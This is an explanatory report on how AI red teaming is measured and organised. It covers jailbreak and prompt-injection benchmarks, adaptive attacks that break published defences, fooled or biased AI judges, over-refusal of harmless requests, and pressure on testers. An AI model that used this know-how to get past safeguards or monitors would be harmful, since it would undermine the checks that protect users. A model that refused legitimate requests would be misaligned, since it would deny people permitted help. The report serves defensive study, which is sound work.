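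In version 1.0, three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell why. The models may have detected the attacks and refused, which would be a sign of good safeguards, but they may instead have failed to understand the disguised requests or replied in a form that the judge misread.

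Even then, a model may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests written in a similar style. The benchmark sends only hazardous prompts, so it can't detect this over-refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a newer index that accounts for it. The index combines four public tests with the company's own test of common attack techniques, and models have to answer harmless requests as well as refuse harmful ones.

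### Errors by the judge

Maple and colleagues checked the version 1.0 judge against 859 replies that people had labelled. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Nine people labelled the first 40 replies and mostly agreed on the final verdict, but one person labelled the rest.

Those error rates can't apply to the full benchmark, so the judge's error rate there is unknown. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe replies and 83.6% of unsafe ones would flag at least 37.9% of any mix of the two, but this judge flagged only 11.08% of replies to plain prompts and 18.65% of replies under attack. The labelled replies were probably harder to judge than most, since many replies in the full benchmark may have been simple refusals.

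Judge errors can distort the gap even when the same judge scores both conditions. Replies to attacks often take unusual forms, such as stories or encoded text, and the judge may make more mistakes on them. If a model never gives an unsafe reply, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of its replies to plain prompts and 13% of its replies to attacks, those errors alone will produce a gap of 8 points, about the average in version 1.0.

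The plain-prompt rates are also imprecise because version 1.0 has only 24 prompts per hazard. The eight models together gave 192 replies to plain prompts about violent crimes, so the published rate of 1.56% means three were unsafe. Maple and colleagues withhold each model's results by hazard until they can publish them with margins of error. For version 1.1, they plan a better judge and more thorough human labelling.

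### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

For version 1.0, MLCommons selected known attacks, tuned their settings on three models, and sent the finished prompts to every system. Each test consisted of one message and one reply, so the attacks couldn't adapt to a model's refusals.

Attack success varies widely by technique. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time on average, and attacks using wrappers and schemas 32.8%, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encoding tricks, direct overrides and perturbations. If only role-play and template attacks were counted, the gap would be about 25 points, more than three times the published average. MLCommons could also shrink the average by adding weak attacks, without making any model safer. Goel and colleagues say that their grades are not an assessment of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

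Longer conversations can also change the results. Cisco, which sells AI security products, attacked 15 models with single messages and with several messages in a row. With several messages, the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, while the rate against Nova Lite fell by almost 35 percentage points. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the models, so nobody can estimate resistance to longer attacks by adding a fixed amount to a single-message score.

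MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret so that developers can't train models on them. This makes a good score more believable, but it doesn't make the attacks adaptive. The secrecy also doesn't cover the plain prompts, which version 1.0 took from a public practice set. A developer who trained on those would raise the model's score on plain prompts, and could widen the resilience gap if the new refusals didn't carry over to attacked prompts. MLCommons plans to switch to its private prompts in version 1.1.

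*JailbreakBench* (2024) instead publishes successful attacks and accepts new ones, including adaptive attacks. Outsiders can check its results more easily, but developers can also train on the published prompts.

Regular updates keep a benchmark current, but they take work. MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for early 2026 and released it in October. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a faster method in which AI agents turn research papers on jailbreaks into working test code. The agents reproduced 30 attacks, with success rates that differed from the published ones by an average of only 0.26 percentage points, although errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Such a system could add new attacks soon after publication, but it would miss those that attackers keep private or invent for a particular target.

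Each renewal also makes new results hard to compare with earlier ones. MLCommons could connect two versions by running both on the same models, as Anthropic did with the older and newer Shade, but it hasn't published such a comparison. Version 0.5 hid the models' names, so outsiders can't match its results with those of version 1.0.

Other standardised scores come closer to measuring an attacker's effort or cover more of the leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to jailbreak a model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but found one for under $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gray Swan tests 54 models on requests for help with chemical weapons, using private prompts and both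 single-message and longer attacks. It estimates that a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon.

### Repairs outside the benchmark

The resilience gap doesn't measure detection, recovery or repair, because the test ends with the model's reply. Two companies could have the same gap even if one repairs jailbreaks in a day and the other takes three months. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that companies that fix jailbreaks quickly have no good way to show this to customers, but the gap doesn't give them one.

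Goel and colleagues recommend retesting whenever a model changes. A company could measure repair time by recording when it learned of a weakness and when the repaired model first passed the retest. The retest would need to include new attacks as well as the old ones.

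## Staffing, cost and authority compared

The attackers in the seven programmes range from salaried government experts to members of the public using a browser in their free time. The programmes differ just as much in who has to fix the problems the attackers find.

| Programme | Who attacks | How many people | Pay | Access | Who acts on findings | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Central red team, product engineers, outside specialists | Unclear; over 100 operations in 2025 | Salaries; terms for outsiders unclear | Products and models before release | Product teams | Operation counts, methods, tools |
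| DARPA's SABER | Government team using contractors' tools | Unclear; about 20 contractor staff on two awards | Known contracts of about $12.6 million | From almost none to full knowledge | Owners of the vehicles and drones, with no repair target | Plan and scoring formula |
| OpenAI | GPT-Red, invited experts, outside assessors | Over 100 outsiders for GPT-4o; six at Apollo Research | Mostly unclear; Transluce takes no fee | From the finished product to versions without outer filters | OpenAI | Failure rates for some models |
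| Anthropic | Automated attackers, bounty hunters | Unclear | Bounties; otherwise unclear | Models with and without safeguards | Anthropic | Success rates, often with attempt budgets |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government experts | About 100 staff in the whole institute | Up to £145,000 below senior leadership | Whatever each company agrees to | The companies, voluntarily | Expert hours, often for unnamed systems |
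| Gray Swan's contests | Anyone who signs up | 464 to 4,508 per contest | Prize pools of $40,000 to $300,000 | Live models in simulated tasks | Developers, if they choose | Success rates by model, a few attacks |
| MLCommons | Software with fixed attacks | No live attackers | Unclear | One message, one reply | Developers, if they choose | Safe-response rates and the gap |

No programme in the table combines independence with the power to order a repair. OpenAI and Anthropic can retrain a model or tighten a filter as soon as someone breaks it, but each also decides which of its own results to publish. The UK institute has less reason to judge a model favourably, but it needs the companies to give it access and act on its findings. Microsoft's central team is independent of the product teams but can't veto a release.

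Costs are hard to compare because the programmes buy different things. Prize money in the spring 2025 agent contest averaged just under $3 per successful attack. Seven hours of an expert's time at the UK institute costs about £560 at its top salary below senior leadership, assuming 1,800 working hours a year and ignoring overheads. SABER's known contracts come to roughly $1.6 million per week of attacks.

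The $3 paid for a prompt that worked on a simulated agent and was sometimes a copy of an earlier prompt. The £560 paid for a method of getting a leading model to answer forbidden questions about biology, and SABER's money pays for tools that other military teams can reuse. Someone who chose a programme by its price per success would always pick the contest, even if their main concern was a product that no contestant could see.

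### Pressure to let the defenders win

An organisation chart doesn't show how much weight a red team's findings carry. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who attacked generative AI systems or worked closely with those who did. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked interviewees to suggest others. The group included staff at technology companies, testers at outsourcing firms, engineers who attacked models in addition to their main job, and university researchers. Only two were women, the average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers drew 266 codes from the transcripts and looked for themes across them.

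Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began only after engineers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release, when a serious finding means delaying the release. One tester recalled that by the fifth day his boss was hinting that the red team should let the defenders win. Another tester's team got into a weather-forecasting system and paused its sensors, which exposed a flaw that the defenders could not fix. Managers at first thought the team's fake disaster reports might make good social-media promotion, but they later ordered the team to stop attacking.

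Both of these testers worked for outside firms. Hiring outsiders evidently doesn't guarantee independence, perhaps because a contractor has a client to keep.

The red teams were also usually outnumbered. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Managers often narrowly limited what the teams could look for. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and had to test whether a government chatbot would produce any of them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her employer aimed to be "the second least" compliant on AI safety. It expected regulators to punish only the worst offender, and thought the safest company would give its customers a worse product.

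One researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how a model's developers trained it look for the bugs they expect from that training, and become less creative. The extra access that helps red teams find flaws faster can therefore also narrow their search. A company could reduce this problem by giving some testers full information and others none.

Seventeen interviews can't show how common these problems are, and people who recommend each other may have the same complaints. The keyword lists also reflect Chinese regulation. But late testing happens elsewhere too, as the UK institute's unfinished check of GPT-5.5 shows. Ren and colleagues recommend studying real users first and starting red teaming during development, so that teams get findings while they can still change the design.

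### Broad teams and narrow ones

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) want red teams to start even earlier, while a company is still deciding whether to build the system. They argue that most AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and miss failures that arise when models, other software and people interact. They would keep the model testing and add "macro-level" work on the whole system, through seven stages from the first idea to retirement.

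At the first stage, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI. After release, it checks whether anyone would notice a gradual decline in the system's performance. When the company retires the system, the team looks at leftover data and at what could go wrong as users move to a replacement. Work across these stages requires lawyers, managers, ethicists and people who know the field of use, as well as technical staff.

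For the hypothetical email assistant, a model-level team would count the injections the model follows. A system-level team would also ask why the assistant needs to search the whole mailbox and whether users see so many approval requests that they stop reading them.

Some evidence supports the diagnosis. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. They concluded that when these practitioners think about risk, they tend to overlook who is using the model, in what setting, and in what kind of conversation. However, neither paper compares a broad team with a narrow one on the same product, so the proposed remedy is untested.

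Practitioners often define the job more narrowly. HackerOne's *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers* describes it as finding real security weaknesses in products that contain AI, which covers the whole product but leaves out many social harms. An opinion article in SecurityBrief warns that a "security-only" label affects who owns the work and how they measure it, even though a chatbot's failures can also hurt people directly.

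Other specialists want to separate AI work from cybersecurity, with its own disclosure centres and bounty rules, because they worry that cybersecurity's habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues, who report this concern, disagree because an attacker will use whichever part of a system is easiest to break. They also cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. None of the conventional teams had exploited an AI component, and the AI teams didn't report scanning a system or analysing its other vulnerabilities. A company that hired only one kind of team would leave part of its product untested.

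The best argument for a narrow team is that its findings are easier to act on. One engineer can reproduce and fix a finding such as "This email makes the assistant forward a contract." One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described a survey in which older people who had received a false AI weather alert said they were unlikely to trust the technology again. That loss of trust may matter more than a leaked contract, but only someone who can redesign or cancel the product can act on it. A broad team without access to such a person will mostly produce reports rather than changes to the product. It makes sense to raise the broad questions with senior managers early, when changes are cheap, and leave later attack testing to specialists.

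### Testers who know the harm first-hand

Microsoft and OpenAI look for outside experts because language and subject knowledge are scarce. Testing for some harms also calls for personal experience of them. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, whom many employers and families there regard as inferior. After 20 minutes of training, each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that prejudice.

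The participants made 82 attempts, of which 52 counted as successes. One participant who had worked as a tutor invented a phone call in which a parent belittles a tutor from a regional university, based on what he had heard about parents in a competitive neighbourhood. An outsider might not have thought of it. But the participants rated the replies themselves and the study had no comparison group of outsiders, so the success rate doesn't prove that experience made them better attackers.

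The red teamers each received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. That is low pay for knowledge a company can't get from its own staff, especially since the work involved provoking a model into insulting their own group.

### Distress and the remedies tried

Distress rose sharply during the 45-minute session, by an average of about 1.1 standard deviations of the individual changes, and negative feelings rose almost as much. Participants also felt afterwards that others saw their group less favorably, though their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for Kim and colleagues to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and many found it empowering to protect others like themselves. The study had no comparison group doing an equally difficult but harmless task, so some of the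 distress could have come from the effort.

Few studies look at people who do red teaming for a living. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 67 people who moderated, labelled or generated potentially harmful material. Nine did red teaming, five of them alongside other content work. These nine were exposed to such material for a median of 15 hours a week, while most of the 67 spent 30 to 40 hours on it.

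Across the whole group, people with more weekly exposure slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), and the link was somewhat stronger for unbroken hours per day (0.43). Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. A survey at a single point in time can't show that exposure caused the poor sleep, and the nine red-teamers are too few to analyse separately. In interviews, Zhang and colleagues also found that testers could feel worse about themselves the better they were at making a model produce harmful output.

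Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *When Testing AI Tests Us*. A content moderator reads what somebody else wrote, while a red-teamer may have to think and write like a white supremacist to get a reply. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not help much. They cite an experiment in which people showed physical signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a virtual character, even though they knew nobody was being hurt. The researchers suggest borrowing protective habits from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators, but they haven't tested these on red teams.

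Organisers have tried several simpler remedies. For its early red teaming, Anthropic gave specific warnings, told participants to stay within their own limits and encouraged them to switch to less harmful tasks. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), it also paid for time instead of setting quotas, because quotas add stress. Prize contests, by contrast, pay only for success. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) adds breaks and mood monitoring to these remedies.

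Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. They gave the others a breathing exercise, a debriefing and a week's access to free counselling, and nobody reported lasting distress. However, they took their final measurements before the exercise and the debriefing, so the results don't show whether either helped.

Testers don't always use the support they are offered. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional help such as therapy, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. Respondents across the whole survey rated disconnecting from work most useful (4.1 on a five-point scale), followed by professional support (3.9). One red-teamer preferred prompts from a prepared list because it was a relief not to have written them. Using a list may protect the tester, but it also replaces creative attack work with a static test set.

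Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support. Managers at one company kept the testing of AI-generated pornography going by gradually moving it to women, whom they thought less likely to quit, but this did not make the work any safer.

Limits on exposure to disturbing material increase the number of testers a company needs. Sixty hours of such work a week would occupy one and a half full-time testers. If the company limits each person to 15 hours, it needs four people and has to find them other work for the rest of the week. Fifteen hours is only the median in a small survey, and nobody has shown that it is safe.

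### Weeks of work in three hours

Automated tools could reduce both the exposure and the labour. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an AI agent that runs a red-team exercise from plain-English instructions. The operator says what to test, and the agent chooses the attacks, runs them, scores the replies and drafts a report. All three researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that builds the agent.

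Dheekonda and colleagues tried the agent on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, with 68 harmful goals. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks made up of 7,727 trials, or about 43 trials a minute, and the operator wrote no code. The researchers say this cuts the work "from weeks to hours".

The three hours were measured, but no human team did the same job to check the figure of weeks. The paper acknowledges that it has no formal test of the agent's choices against an expert's. It also says that a full exercise would take days, since this one used only a few kinds of attack. Taking days instead of weeks would still save a lot of time.

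The paper's headline success rate is 85%, but its own breakdown lists 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. Full jailbreaks are therefore 59.5% of the 674 attacks, and adding the partial ones gives 62.5%. The 85% matches the tool's 573 "findings" divided by 674. Of those findings, 421 have a severity of medium or higher, which equals the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined. The other 152 have low severity, so the headline rate appears to include them even though the model refused those attacks.

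A person needs to check the findings because the same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and Dheekonda and colleagues warn that automated judges can invent or exaggerate findings. Their tool lets a person correct each verdict. At five minutes each, checking all 573 findings would take about 48 hours, or more than a working week. The reviewer would also be reading the worst replies one after another, so automation could reduce the total hours of human work but make each hour more disturbing.

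Repair takes longer still. Suppose a manual exercise takes 248 hours: 80 to prepare and run the attacks, 48 to check the results, and 120 to repair the system and retest it. If an agent cuts the attack work by 96%, to three hours, the total falls by only 31%, to 171 hours. The saving would be smaller if the agent also produced more findings to check.

Red-teamers doubted such tools before this one appeared. Eleven of the 15 whom Ren and colleagues asked had high hopes for automation but didn't rely on the available tools, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One did use ChatGPT to turn a few good pieces of misinformation into many variations, and the rest of his team adopted the method. Most teams may first save time by using automation to produce quick variations on human ideas.

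### Stopping a release and clearing a backlog

A red team's findings matter most when they can delay a product. One engineer in Ren and colleagues' study tested an app for trying on make-up and clothing virtually. The app's early results did not meet Apple's App Store requirements for release, which she said created a lot of pressure. Colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

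Apple set that standard, so the app's makers couldn't lower it to meet a deadline. A developer that decides whether to hold back its own model applies its own standard to its own results. Unless it publishes the standard beforehand, outsiders can't tell how badly a model has to fail before the company stops a release.

Most findings call for a repair, and repairs can fall behind when red teams find flaws faster. If a red team reports 50 flaws a month and engineers fix 40, the backlog grows by 10 a month. If a new tool doubles the reports to 100 and nobody hires more engineers, it grows by 60.

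AI developers have the advantage that a single round of retraining or a new permission rule may stop hundreds of attacks. When a weakness can't be fully patched, Sinha and colleagues recommend recording it as a class and separately listing the attacks that exploit it. A thousand prompts might then count as one open problem. The danger is that a team closes the class after blocking only the prompts it already knows.

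Majumdar and colleagues say red teaming is only for show unless the organisation logs and ranks every risk, repairs the important ones and checks that the repairs haven't caused new problems. They don't expect the organisation to fix every risk.

### The EU code and the OWASP manual

Outside rules could give red teams more authority, at least at the largest developers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but it helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. CSET considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects those companies to test and secure their models.

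The code's strongest staffing requirement is for outside evaluators. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models, unless they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they can't find a suitably qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a good deal, because people with these skills are scarce and several of the best groups already work with the developers. The code also calls for companies to update their risk analysis with what they learn after release.

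A company that builds an email assistant on someone else's model would usually fall outside that chapter. It could instead use the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security. NeuralTrust (2026), a contributor, announced in July that the manual was open for public comment, and OWASP's page for version 1.0 is dated 20 October.

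OWASP's manual divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the parts of a system that an attacker could reach, exploitation, persistence (testing whether an attacker who gets in can stay in), impact assessment, reporting and remediation. OWASP also asks for reproducible findings, measurable outcomes and close work with the defenders.

By that standard, Gray Swan's contests and the MLCommons benchmark cover only part of the job, since both leave remediation to the developers. A company that follows the manual has to staff the last phase itself. It could assign a named engineer and a deadline to every serious finding, and require a senior manager to sign if the product ships before the repair is ready.

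## When a falling attack success rate shows progress

OWASP's manual calls for measurable outcomes from red teams, and the one most teams can show their managers is a falling attack success rate (ASR). The rate may have fallen because the system became harder to break, but it may also have fallen because the team allowed fewer tries, picked harder targets, reran attacks that the developers had already trained against, or switched to a judge that misses more successful attacks. The MLCommons resilience gap shrank alongside several changes of this kind.

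### Two conditions for comparing rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) likens an attack success rate (ASR) to the survival rate in a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive, compared with 40% on the old one. These rates describe the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new drug is better also covers patients outside it. That claim would be unjustified if the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three. An ASR likewise only estimates an underlying probability.

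The paper, whose authors all work at Microsoft, defines that probability with a threat model in three parts:

- *s*, the success criterion, is the verdict an ideal expert would give on whether a reply is truly harmful (1) or not (0).
- *D*, the goal distribution, is the whole population of harmful requests that the test should represent.
- *C*, the conditions, covers the attacker's access, information, resources and constraints.

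For a test with one try per request, the quantity behind the ASR is

α = Pr[s(reply, request) = 1], for a request drawn at random from D under conditions C

A red team never observes α directly, so it estimates it with a short list of requests in place of D and a fallible judge in place of s. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs support a claim about safety only if the two αs are the same kind of quantity (conceptual coherence) and the lists and judges measure them accurately (measurement validity). A larger sample narrows the margin of error but does not correct a failure of either condition.

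Chouldechova and colleagues demonstrate the first problem with an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods. That study counted a method as successful if any of about 50 tries worked, but it tried the plain requests, its baseline, only once each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, an old Meta model, the baseline scored 31% and the best method scored 88%. When Chouldechova's team sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, with the randomness of the replies set high, at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of the best method's apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

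### Fewer tries and easier lists

Suppose a system's one-try ASR falls from 6% to 1%. If tries are independent and all targets are equally hard, an attacker with 100 tries at each target will do much better:

before: 1 − 0.94^100 ≈ 99.8%

after: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The one-try success rate fell from 6% to 1%, but an attacker who makes a hundred tries still succeeds against 63% of targets. A team that compared the old one-try rate with the new hundred-try rate would wrongly report that the system had become much more vulnerable.

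The one-try success rate can fall even when a system has become easier to break with repeated tries. Suppose the original 6% came from 50 goals, and attacks succeeded 60% of the time on five of them and never on the other 45. A hundred tries per goal would succeed on only those five, or 10% of the goals. If attacks on the new version succeed 1% of the time on every goal, the one-try rate falls to 1%, but a hundred tries per goal will succeed on about 63% of the goals.

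Real attack methods can change places in this way. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two methods on GPT-4.1-mini. The method with the lower success rate on one try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. To predict such curves, they assume that the chance of success varies across targets according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. For large N this gives

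ASR at N tries ≈ 1 − c × N^(−a)

The constants *c* and *a* depend on how the chances are spread across targets, and a small *a* means that many targets are almost unbreakable. From 100 tries per target, the method predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries to within two percentage points on average, while a simpler estimate was off by about 12 points. If *a* is 0.5, one-try rates of 6% and 1% become about 73% and 43% at 100 tries, well below what they would be if all targets were equally hard. A team can make this estimate only if it keeps the results for each target rather than just the average.

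The tries also have to differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that made a hundred tries per request but sent the same prompt each time to a model with its randomness turned off, so the result was close to one try repeated a hundred times. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct replies the tries produced, which takes one line of code.

The choice of goals can change the ASR just as much. Suppose attacks work 20% of the time on easy goals and 2% of the time on hard ones. The same attacks on the same system then give an ASR of 11% if the goals are split evenly, and 5.6% if there are four hard goals for every easy one.

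Some attack goals don't belong on the list. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that the earlier jailbreak study had labelled as forbidden political activity under OpenAI's rules. Only one clearly broke the rules, seven were borderline and two were fine. The jailbreak study had reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A developer could have lowered those rates by making its model refuse legitimate questions about campaigning.

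Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a blog post from a company that makes red-teaming software, suggests a quick check, which is to send the requests without an attack first. If many already "succeed", the list of requests is faulty, the scoring is faulty, or the system has few safeguards for an attack to defeat.

### Stale attacks and adaptive ones

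Google nearly misread a falling attack success rate. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions hidden in material it retrieves for a user. The team trained the model on attacks through email and kept attacks through calendar entries for testing. An attack counted as successful only if the model sent a user's private data, such as a passport number, to the attacker. The team first reran 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, then let three automated attackers adapt to Gemini 2.5.

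| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks, rerun unchanged | 92% | 18% |
| Most successful adaptive attacker, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Most successful adaptive attacker, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Average of three adaptive attackers on both tasks | 89% | 42% |

The training did help, cutting one adaptive attacker's success rate on the calendar task from 98.6% to zero. But a determined attacker could still succeed almost every time on one of the two tasks, even though results on the old list suggested that Google had nearly solved the problem. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness. All these figures are for the model without the product's other safeguards. Adding a standing warning after the outside text cut the 94.6% success rate to 6.2%.

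Old attacks sometimes succeed more often than adaptive ones. In tests of three attacks against eight defences on Gemini 2.0, the adaptive version matched or beat the old one in 16 of the 24 combinations, but the old one did better in the other eight. This is perhaps because the defence gave the adapting program poor feedback without stopping the best attacks. A team should therefore run both kinds and report the higher success rate.

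In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere found the same weakness across 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and the success rate against one rose from 2% on a static test to 96%. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search broke 69%, while human contestants collectively broke all of them.

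Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attackers' computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Their 90% success rate is therefore a poor forecast of what an ordinary criminal would achieve. It does show that the original near-zero rates were weak evidence of how the defences would hold up against a skilled attacker. The US agent-hijacking test showed something similar when new attacks raised the success rate against an unchanged model from 11% to 81%.

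Later work has mostly confirmed this for defences that rely on an AI model to recognise the attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested several of these defences on a small open model. Some that had low attack success rates against static attacks failed against up to 50% of adaptive ones.

Defences in ordinary software outside the model may do better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that kept learning over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was a filter in the application's code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks were independent, the true leak rate is probably below 0.02%. But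 the secrets were planted in advance, so a program could search for them. A rule that catches a misleading summary is much harder to write.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter test of such outside defences, in which the attacker knows the rules they enforce. The paper leaves open whether they will hold. The test would also count how often a defence asks the user for approval, since people who see too many requests may approve a bad one.

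A failed adaptive attack does not prove that a model can resist adaptive attacks. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injections, tested its models with PISmith, one of the tools from the PIPETTE study. In most set-ups, PISmith never found a successful attack to learn from. The paper says that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims only that its models resist static attacks.

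In the newest reply, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) note that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built an attacker from several AI agents that share notes, and it still succeeded reliably. Every model they tested was less resistant when a more capable model ran the attack.

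These tests left out Gemini's external safeguards and asked for harmless actions that the user hadn't requested, which look less suspicious than a request to steal data, so the success rates don't directly measure the risk to users. They still complicate any long-running record, because the same 100 tries produce a stronger attack each time the team upgrades the model behind its attacker.

### How much depends on the judge

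In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu (2026) kept the attacks and replies fixed and changed only the judge. They used Garak, a free scanner that sends known attacks to a model and scores the replies mostly by matching words and patterns. They collected about 23,000 replies from three models and had an AI judge score the same replies. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six of those categories.

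Another AI model then acted as referee. In the 22 disputed categories, it agreed with Garak's own scoring 72% of the time and with the AI judge 89% of the time. Erez and colleagues conclude that a reported ASR can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, depending on the judge. This is a worst case, because their margin is the share of replies on which the AI judge and the referee disagreed, which assumes that every disagreement shifts the ASR the same way. The referee also makes mistakes, though it matched one researcher's verdicts on 93% of 200 replies.

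Replacing Garak's rules in a few of the worst categories raised judging accuracy from 72% to 82% and added only 15 cents to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing them in all 22 categories added $5.25 and was slightly less accurate than replacing them in 17, because the simple rules were more accurate in some categories.

Attacks also make replies harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used AI judges with 6,642 human verdicts and found them on average only slightly better than chance. People labeled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals. The judges would look better on an ordinary test, but the flagged replies are the ones that determine the attack success rate.

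False alarms inflate the attack success rate most when the attacker gets many tries. Suppose a system never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of replies. If the errors are independent, the judge will report at least one success on 63% of targets after 100 tries each. A team that allows more tries per target therefore needs a judge with fewer false alarms.

A judge that is equally accurate overall on two systems can still favour one of them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. It tends to miss successes on one system, which gives a measured ASR of 46%, and to raise false alarms on the other, which gives 60%. This could easily happen with two versions of one product if the newer version starts its refusals with a long, helpful-sounding preamble.

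### A fall from 12% to 6%

Suppose 60 of 500 attacks on the email assistant succeed in one quarter and 30 of 500 in the next. The ASR has halved, from 12% (95% interval 9.4% to 15.1%) to 6% (4.2% to 8.4%). The intervals don't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

These intervals assume that the judge is always right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

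true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge catches. Say the first quarter's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.04. Then

(0.12 − 0.04) ÷ (0.80 − 0.04) ≈ 10.5%

About 42 of the 60 reported successes were real, and the judge missed another 10 or 11 real successes. If it scored the second quarter with the same error rates, the true success rate fell to 2.6%, and the improvement was larger than the reported rates showed.

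But suppose the team switched to a stricter judge that never raises a false alarm and catches only half of the real successes. The second quarter's true rate is then

(0.06 − 0) ÷ (0.50 − 0) = 12%

Nothing improved. The new judge simply missed 30 of the 60 successful attacks.

The team also has to estimate the judge's error rates, which adds uncertainty. If the error rates were known exactly, the first quarter's corrected interval would be about 6.8% to 14.3%. Estimating them from 100 real successes and 100 real failures widens the interval to about 4.6% to 16.5%, mostly because a small error in the false-positive rate applies across hundreds of failed attacks.

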